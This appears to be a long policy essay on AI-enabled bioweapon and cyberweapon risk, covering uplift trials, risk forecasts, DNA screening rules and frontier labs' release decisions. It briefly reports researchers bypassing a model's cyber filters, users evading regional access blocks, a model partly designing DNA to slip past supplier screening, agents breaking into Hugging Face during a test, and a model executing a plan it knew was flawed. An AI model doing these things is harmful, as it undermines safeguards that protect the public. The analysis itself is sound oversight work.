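*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from a project by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analysed participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests that the beginners were held back not only by a lack of practical skill but also by the models' mistakes. In the paper's example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

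Hong and colleagues had noticed the same weakness. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A trained biologist might have spotted the errors, but beginners usually can't, so the unskilled attackers in Amodei's argument would have struggled to use the models of 2025.

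AI made a much larger difference when the work was only on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

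The multiplier applies to a low starting point. According to the blogger thinkingaides, accuracy in *Novice Uplift?* rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. But the models alone often did better than the beginners who were using them. The Hindustan Times article reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, beginners with AI averaged 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%.

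So beginners were getting much less out of the models than the models could provide. Better training might close part of that gap. A system that tells the user what to do next and asks for a photograph of the result might also help, because the beginner would no longer have to know which questions to ask.

### What a trial of 2025 models leaves open

The participants mostly used models available in June 2025. They had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the last two weeks or so, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final days. The models of late 2026 are more than a year newer, and the transcript analysis suggests that they give better advice on exactly the points where the older ones failed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly for this reason.

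The trial is also hard to repeat for each new model. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work. The next one could be quicker now that people know how to run it, but companies would probably still replace the tested models before the results came out.

None of this means that the newer models give beginners a large advantage in the laboratory, since a user can contaminate the cells even when the model recommends the right materials. The trial supports the claim that in 2025 AI gave a modest benefit to untrained people who had little practice in using it. It is weak evidence for or against a larger benefit in 2026, and developers who cite it to show that a current model is safe are relying on a test of older models and unpracticed users.

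### The case that hands and materials still matter

Sceptics say that making a pathogen has always depended more on skill than on information. In the Hindustan Times article, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. When a delicate experiment fails, somebody has to work out why and do better next time. Biologists call the ability to do this *tacit knowledge*, which comes from practice and can't be learned from textbooks.

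Participants in the trial had a professional laboratory, but a real group would have to get the materials and equip its own without raising suspicion. It would probably end up working in a makeshift room, where more things go wrong. It would then still have to produce a pathogen that spreads among people, which is far harder than producing the trial's harmless virus. About 93% of the participants who had only the internet failed at that simplified version.

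This is a strong case, but the trial also contains some evidence against it. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends so much on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the beginners without AI managed it anyway. They had much more trouble assembling DNA. A large part of that task was choosing the right materials, and the models gave bad advice about this, but their advice can improve without users gaining any manual skill.

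Materials have also become cheaper. The Hindustan Times article mentions toolkits, sold online for a few hundred dollars, for assembling and growing proteins and viruses. These kits are far from being working weapons, but their availability makes the comparison with enriched uranium seem rather weak.

The sceptics are right that nobody has shown that a beginner can make a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help, and nobody should try to show it. But hands-on skill seems to be a smaller obstacle than many of them thought, at least for the early steps. Buying what is needed and avoiding detection may be larger obstacles, and a functioning government can make both harder.

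### How likely is an epidemic?

Since no such attack has happened, estimates of the risk come from judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. They were asked about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year as a baseline, and at 1.5% if AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

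The latest models already score about as well as teams of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is:

1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3%, at the baseline

1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14, or 14%, with the more capable models

Every epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people, which gives a lower bound on expected deaths:

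0.003 × 100,000 = 300 a year at the baseline

0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500 a year with the more capable models

Over ten years, the second figure comes to about 15,000. To lower the risk from 1.5% back to 0.3%, safeguards would have to prevent four out of five of these epidemics.

The true expected toll is probably a good deal higher, because some epidemics would kill far more than 100,000. Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, tried to include those epidemics in a model for the research organisation GovAI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate expected harm from the results of capability tests. It starts from a 0.1% yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points,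 and a separate study found that AI also helped significantly with the operational side of an attack, that chance might rise to 0.6%.

Righetti equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages, which works out at $12 million per death. If the 10,000 refers to the increase in risk, the average epidemic in the model kills about 2 million people:

10,000 ÷ 0.005 = 2,000,000

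(If it refers to the whole 0.6%, the average is about 1.7 million.) Either figure is close to the toll in the story of the five attackers.

The models of mid-2025 probably did not meet Righetti's condition. In the laboratory trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it. Because the numbers were small, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from roughly −10 to +7 points, but it still excludes an increase of ten points. The trial's tasks were also easier than synthesising influenza.

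Forecasters seem to have read the trial in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked people to predict its results, and on average they expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the actual results. Participants also said that if a future trial found that AI multiplied the success rate by five, they would consider an outbreak about twice as likely. Doubling the 0.3% baseline gives 0.6%, well below the 1.5% in the earlier survey. Perhaps people respond more cautiously to a lab experiment than to impressive test scores, and they may be right to.

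If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without one would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates. "Human-caused", taken literally, also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states. All of these forecasts concern epidemics far smaller than Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, which is 12,000 times the survey's minimum. They support the claim that a terrible attack is possible within a decade, but give no probability for the end of civilization.

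### Checking who buys DNA

The most developed defence outside the AI model is a check when someone tries to turn a design into physical DNA. Biologists often order DNA made to specification from companies, and some laboratories make their own with benchtop machines. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the supplier usually compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

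Many companies already run these checks voluntarily. Jason Gammack, who heads one of them, asks for binding rules in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, because a supplier that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. An attacker can order from the least careful company that will ship to them, so careful checks at other companies won't stop them.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes part of this compulsory. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan set out its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides,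 the units of the genetic code, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also check their customers' identity, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the screening software hasn't authorised.

A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

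Its obvious weakness is that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and a terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. Some suppliers may find it simpler to screen everybody, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes they will. But Severance and Jordan point out that nothing obliges them to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Severance and Jordan want Congress to combine two bills that would cover every supplier.

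*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, describes other gaps. Esvelt worries that an attacker could split a dangerous order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many older benchtop machines remain in use, and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the standards agency will get the money to do all this in time. All three still regard the policy as progress.

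AI could also weaken the screening of DNA orders. Gammack explains that software designed to find known threats becomes less reliable if AI can redesign a sequence to look different but do the same harm. The screening rules are American, but ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may still adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

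Even incomplete screening can deter people. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. If 80% screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 28% of suppliers would still fill it:

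1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

An attacker who picked a supplier at random would still have a 72% chance of being refused, and might also be investigated by the FBI. This deters attackers only if they can't tell which suppliers are careless, so the funder also wants companies and governments to keep that uncertain. A suspicious supplier might frighten a small group much as the police frightened Aum Shinrikyo's leaders.

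### After the pathogen is released

If prevention fails, the number of deaths depends a great deal on how soon somebody notices. Hospitals usually see the first patients, but laboratories can also look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. Suppose infections double every five days. Noticing the outbreak 20 days sooner means four fewer doublings, and so one sixteenth as many infected people when the response begins:

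2⁴ = 16

AI may help identify engineered pathogens. Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists a *Wired* report on Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

Vaccines take longer. In the COVID-19 pandemic, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine, which was a record. An engineered virus could kill a great many people in that time. Until a vaccine arrives, people have to rely on masks, ventilation, isolation and hospitals with spare beds. These work against most airborne germs, including new ones and perhaps even mirror bacteria. Gronvall would put more money into vaccine research and hospital preparation because they would be just as useful in a natural pandemic. A society can therefore justify that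 spending without first agreeing on how likely an attack is.

According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

*Attribution* means working out who was responsible. It can stop an attacker from striking again, and it may deter people who expect to be caught. It has often been slow. In June 1994 Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, and nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took more than eight years to close its case, and Ivins died before he could stand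 trial. A piece from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, also in the News Wire's list, warns that AI could help design agents that existing methods can't trace, but says AI could also improve those methods.

### Lone attackers and states

None of these defences stops every attempt, so RAND's strategy of August 2026 combines several. The Hindustan Times report lists its layers as restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities, screening purchases of the ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. If four independent layers each stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would get through (0.5⁴). For a weapon that could end civilization, defences might have to stop 999 attempts out of 1,000, which would require each of the four layers to stop about 82%.

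Those figures are too optimistic because the layers aren't really independent. Someone clever enough to get past an AI model's safeguards is also more likely to get past a DNA supplier. This matters most when the attacker is a state.

A lone attacker or small group has to buy what it needs from strangers, any of whom might become suspicious. Screening, customer checks and ordinary police work are therefore fairly good defences against such people. The threat of punishment is a poor defence, at least against those who expect to die or don't care what happens afterwards.

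A government is in almost the opposite position. It can make its own DNA, employ its own virologists and run secret laboratories within its own borders, where no foreign police force can search. It also needs AI less, because it has always been able to hire experts. The Soviet Union had a very large biological weapons programme decades before today's chatbots existed. But a government has much more reason to fear being identified, because it has cities, leaders and an economy to lose.

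A government that releases a contagious disease also risks infecting its own population. That risk has probably restrained states, but it would restrain them less if they could vaccinate their own people in advance, or if biology advanced enough to allow the attacks on people of particular ancestries that Amodei fears.

Early detection and treatment help against any attacker, and they are the only defences on the list that still work if investigators never identify who was responsible.

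### Who has accepted the risk

The American government has tolerated much of this danger without publicly justifying it. It issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline the president had set by executive order, and the policy leaves private buyers to Congress. There may be good legal reasons for leaving them out, since the White House can attach conditions to federal grants more easily than it can regulate a whole market.

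In a June 2026 open letter, reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in urging Congress to make screening compulsory. They accepted that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. The request is sensible, and it is easy for AI companies to make because, as ChinaTalk observes, most of the burden falls on the companies that make DNA.

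If Congress passes the new law, a small group will find it harder to make a virus using an AI model's advice. The law will not cover suppliers who sell only abroad, or give people there any say in how much more danger an American company is allowed to expose them to.

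## Selling a model that could help make biological weapons

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new AI model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that block advanced work in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, was the same model with some filters lifted. In its *System Card* (2026), a public account of its safety tests, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. It judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons of this kind to be "low, but higher than for any previous model", and accepted that risk when it released the model.

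### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for these weapons, meaning stated abilities of a model that trigger extra safeguards or limits on its release.

A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

A model reaches *CB-2*, the threshold for new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the world-leading experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. A well-funded team with such a model could get from design to attack without recruiting one of these experts.

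The attackers in CB-1 are small groups, like the five people with a rented AI system, while those in CB-2 are mostly states and very rich organisations.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, as it has many of its earlier models, although it says nobody can be fully confident that the model meets the definition. This caution took fairly little extra effort, because the company already had the safeguards CB-1 calls for. The decision about CB-2 was harder.

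### What the model could do without safeguards

The most worrying result came from a harmless exercise in which Anthropic asked six teams to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an expert in using language models, and 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

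With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck alone (3/6 × 2/5 = 0.2). So the result fits the idea that the model wiped out the specialists' advantage, but the same result would not be very surprising if they had kept a small one. The time saved is also an estimate, not a measurement.

Mythos 5 also did well on narrower tasks. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 skilled people a problem in predicting how genetic sequences behave, and the model's average score beat 90% of theirs. In a test of designing DNA that could get past suppliers' screening, it had some success with two of ten pathogens.

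The model did less well when teams tried to plan a whole attack on paper. Five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but it helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had at least one critical gap. This is consistent with the sceptics' view that materials and practical skill are still serious obstacles.

### Why Anthropic placed it below CB-2

Anthropic gives two main reasons. First, the model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced a new idea that experts found convincing, and its designs were often needlessly complicated. Second, its judgement was poor. It offered optimistic plans that reviewers forced it to retract, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a user's plan and carried the plan out anyway. Anthropic adds that models tend to do better in tests than in real work.

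These are good reasons to think that the model can't replace a great scientist, but they are less reassuring about a team whose competent scientists can supply the judgement themselves. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 can probably speed up such a team and materially improve its chances. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, relaying reporting by *The Guardian*, experts see organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff as the more immediate danger. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says in the same article that AI amplifies the expertise such organisations already have. A model can do this without crossing a threshold based on whether AI *replaces* an expert.

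The wording of the threshold has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. There is a case for the stricter new test, since a good textbook can significantly help someone too. But a model that "can significantly uplift" threat actors would probably have exceeded the old threshold, and it falls just short of the new one.

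Anthropic also placed later models above CB-1 and below CB-2. It did so for Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", for Mythos 5.1 in September. It kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1.

### The filters, and the suspension in June

The main safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects advanced biology, the request goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) or gets no answer. Older classifiers block help with known weapons. Anthropic also pays people who find flaws in these safeguards, looks for patterns of misuse, and guards the model's parameters against theft. Vetted scientists can apply for access to the model's full biological abilities.

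In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The *System Card* says they significantly reduce the risk from new weapons, with one large exception. A sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered model, for example by stealing it. The company did not think such states were making this a priority.

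Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch, for reasons unrelated to biological risk. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the cybersecurity filters and got the model to identify flaws in software. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from outside the company, also describes the added guardrails as filters on cybersecurity queries.

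Anthropic says the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The *System Card* gives no comparable figure for the biology filters, but suppose they also stopped 99% of attempts. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because Anthropic can ban a user after a few suspicious requests, and a trick that has failed once will usually fail again. Anthropic says it's probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such tricks.

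Anthropic has since loosened the biology filters. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. If nearly all of the redirected requests were of that kind, the change reduced safety only slightly, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

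### Benefits and marginal risk

A model that does weeks of biological work in two days could speed up research on vaccines, cures and crops. This is a strong argument for letting scientists use Mythos 5, but it does little to justify selling Fable 5 to everyone, because Fable 5's filters are meant to withhold frontier biology. The case for selling Fable 5 has to rest mainly on its other uses, such as programming, and on everyday medical questions.

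The release also looks more acceptable if it has a small *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Fable 5 passes biology requests to a model that was already on sale, so the added biological risk should be close to zero when the filters work. Most of the added risk comes from filter failures and theft of the model.

But a series of small additions can make a large total. Suppose each of five successive releases raised the yearly risk by a fifth compared with the release before. Every one of those steps might look tolerable, yet the final risk would be about two and a half times the original:

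1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

"Higher than for any previous model" is therefore a warning, even when it follows "low". Anthropic also gives no number for "low" in the *System Card*, and the word could honestly describe a 1 in 100 chance or a 1 in 100,000 chance. If an attack would kill 2 million people, roughly the average death toll of an epidemic in Righetti's model, the first chance means 20,000 expected deaths and the second means 20.

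### Would others release it anyway?

A company might also argue that withholding its model achieves nothing, because a competitor will sell a similar one with weaker safeguards. Anthropic accepted a version of this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework" for reducing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's original policy pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this pledge. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

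The change was less drastic than it sounds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections and promised to match competitors' safeguards when these are more effective and cost about the same. But some stronger protections became recommendations for the whole industry, including Security Level 4, a demanding RAND standard for protecting models against theft. That is awkward because theft by a state is the weakness Anthropic admits to in the *System Card*.

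Dropping the pledge probably didn't change whether Anthropic released Fable 5, since the company judged the model's safeguards good enough. It matters more for a later model whose safeguards fall short. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for going back on its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better. In his favour, a rule that stops the company after a bad test result also gives it a strong motive not to find one. Without the rule, the company can more easily admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission also does less to stop it from going ahead.

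The argument about competitors is weaker than it first appears, because timing matters. Suppose a new model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2 million people, and a competitor will release an equally dangerous model in six months whatever happens. Releasing now still adds six months of risk:

0.002 × 0.5 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 expected deaths

These inputs are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any company with a lead. A company that is catching up can say that similarly dangerous models are already on sale, but Anthropic could hardly say this about the most capable model it had trained.

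The argument that competitors would release such a model anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If three companies each release a model because they expect the other two to, all three predictions are correct, even though an agreement binding all three might have prevented every release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, their standards could weaken together.

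So the prospect of a rival's release is mainly a reason for rules that bind every company. To its credit, Anthropic's post about Fable 5's return calls for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. The suspension also makes it harder to believe that nobody can stop a release, because it showed that a government can take a leading model off the market within days, though the order lasted less than three weeks and didn't cover foreign companies.

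### The seller as judge

Anthropic wrote the thresholds, chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and then sold the model. Biodefence specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also tested the model, and SecureBio helped to design some of the tests. But no outside body appears to have reviewed the unpublished evidence and confirmed the company's conclusion.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, comes closest. Its reviewers agree, from the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below CB-2, but they note that the finding depends heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also find it "highly concerning" that Anthropic asked no third party to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it gave outsiders a near-final version to assess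 other risks.

An outside review can find weaknesses in a company's risk assessment. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D, a separate concern from biological weapons, was very low. METR examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, using some unpublished material from the company, and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reports that the Trust has not asked for one.

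Anthropic is no worse than its competitors in this respect. Before version 3.0 of its policy existed, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first, with 34%. The researchers add that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That gives the promises some force, but the company still writes them and can change them. By July 2026, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

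Outsiders would bear most of the harm from a mistaken judgement. According to Digi24, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told *The Guardian* that no country yet has an official policy to protect people from this kind of misuse. He wants independent tests of new models to be compulsory before release. The one government that intervened in June was trying to stop foreigners from using the model rather than protect them from its misuse.

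### Vaccine research or weapons research?

All of these safeguards depend on somebody recognising a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) shows how difficult that is. It describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which researchers sought help with virus or toxin research that might have contributed to biological weapons.

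In one case from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for *gain-of-function* research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. It can lead to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In another case, Digi24 reports, researchers planned experiments that might help a bird flu virus spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

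Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the researchers or their countries, partly because it wasn't sure what the researchers were trying to do. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

The company was suspicious partly because the researchers had evaded its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. Evading the blocks is weak evidence of harmful intent, since an honest scientist in a blocked country would have to do the same to use Claude. Disguising the purpose is stronger evidence, although people with harmless aims also reword a request after a refusal.

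Even a very accurate filter would mostly catch innocent people. Suppose 10,000 scientists ask about risky viruses and ten of them want a weapon. A filter that flags 95% of the dangerous scientists and only 5% of the others produces:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 dangerous people flagged

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 innocent people flagged

About 98% of the people flagged would be innocent. A real filter would probably do worse, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher can ask the same question.

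*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are evidence of serious research linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", but not evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. The researchers have training and laboratories, so they are much closer to the attackers that CB-2 describes than to amateurs. With one exception, none of the misuse in the whole report involved Fable or Mythos models. The researchers used weaker models, including the Opus family, to which Fable 5 sends the biology questions it won't answer.

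Because the wording of a request reveals so little, Anthropic wants to verify who its users are and which institutions they belong to. It has set up a biology access programme for Fable 5.1 with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. That should keep out most impostors, but it would not have kept out Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. To catch somebody like him, the company would have to track what a trusted user did over time, which it says requires retaining data. Yet until a new monitoring system is ready, it lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

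## Cyberweapons: releasing GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, two days after putting the model in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. The terms resemble those that Anthropic set for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public can buy Astra with its most dangerous hacking skills blocked, while a small group of vetted users gets access to more of them. OpenAI can also argue that defenders who get the model first might remove many weaknesses before attackers can use them, because programmers can fix a flaw in software and send the fix to every computer that runs it. This argument works less well for biology.

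### When hacking becomes a superweapon

A cyberattack would be a superweapon only if it shut down power, water, communications or finance across a whole country for weeks. Most hacking does limited damage, such as when criminals steal card numbers or lock a hospital's files for ransom.

No cyberattack so far has come close to leaving a country without power or water for long. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by working the switches by hand. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a *worm*, meaning malicious software that spreads from computer to computer on its own. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it reached companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to the White House.

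A town without power can normally borrow generators and repair crews from its neighbours, but a large outage may leave them without power too. The length of an outage matters because hospitals usually keep only a few days of generator fuel. When it runs out, people who depend on ventilators or dialysis are among the first to die. Water pumps stop, pharmacies can't restock insulin, and people without a working phone can't call an ambulance.

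Hurricane Maria gives a rough idea of the death toll. It knocked out Puerto Rico's electricity in September 2017, and some areas had none for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than normal had died by the following February, or about 0.09% of the population. The same rate in a country of 50 million people would mean:

0.0009 × 50,000,000 = 45,000 deaths

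The storm itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico and blocked roads, so this estimate may be too high for a cyberattack. But the island also got help from the mainland, and a whole country without power might get much less help. Either way, the toll is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

The biosecurity specialists' higher estimate, for a world with more capable models, implied at least 1,500 expected deaths a year from human-caused epidemics. For cyberattacks to match that, an outage that killed 45,000 people would need a yearly chance of about 3%:

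1,500 ÷ 45,000 ≈ 0.03

OpenAI has not published a probability for such an attack, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes catastrophes it wants to prevent, including a worm that attacks a widely used system, an intrusion into international finance that costs billions, and the disruption of industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and water works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a threshold that NotPetya would not have met.

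### High and Critical

An *exploit* is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. A *hardened* system has extra protections that make flaws difficult to exploit.

Under the framework, a model has *High* cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how much hacking people can do. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws useful in real operations.

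A model is *Critical* if, with the right tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI worries about this level because one person acting alone could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

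The High and Critical levels are less distinct than they look. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can write zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or help meaningfully with complex and stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites. The two levels therefore differ largely in how many systems the model can break into and how much help it needs.

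In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical.

The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only part of the work. It stopped any use of Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and delayed its largest training run until 28 August, but smaller projects continued. Part of the pause was a response to a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

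OpenAI could fairly reply that it wasn't sure Astra was Critical until September, and that it had the safeguards by then. But if the rule applies only once a company is sure, it requires very little, because a company can always finish its safeguards before its assessment.

### What the models can break into

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would differ by three or more completions about one time in four.

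These results are good evidence that a model can keep a long attack on course by itself. They are much weaker evidence that it could attack a real company, because nobody was defending the network. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the attacker at each step, and ended the attack whenever they did. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

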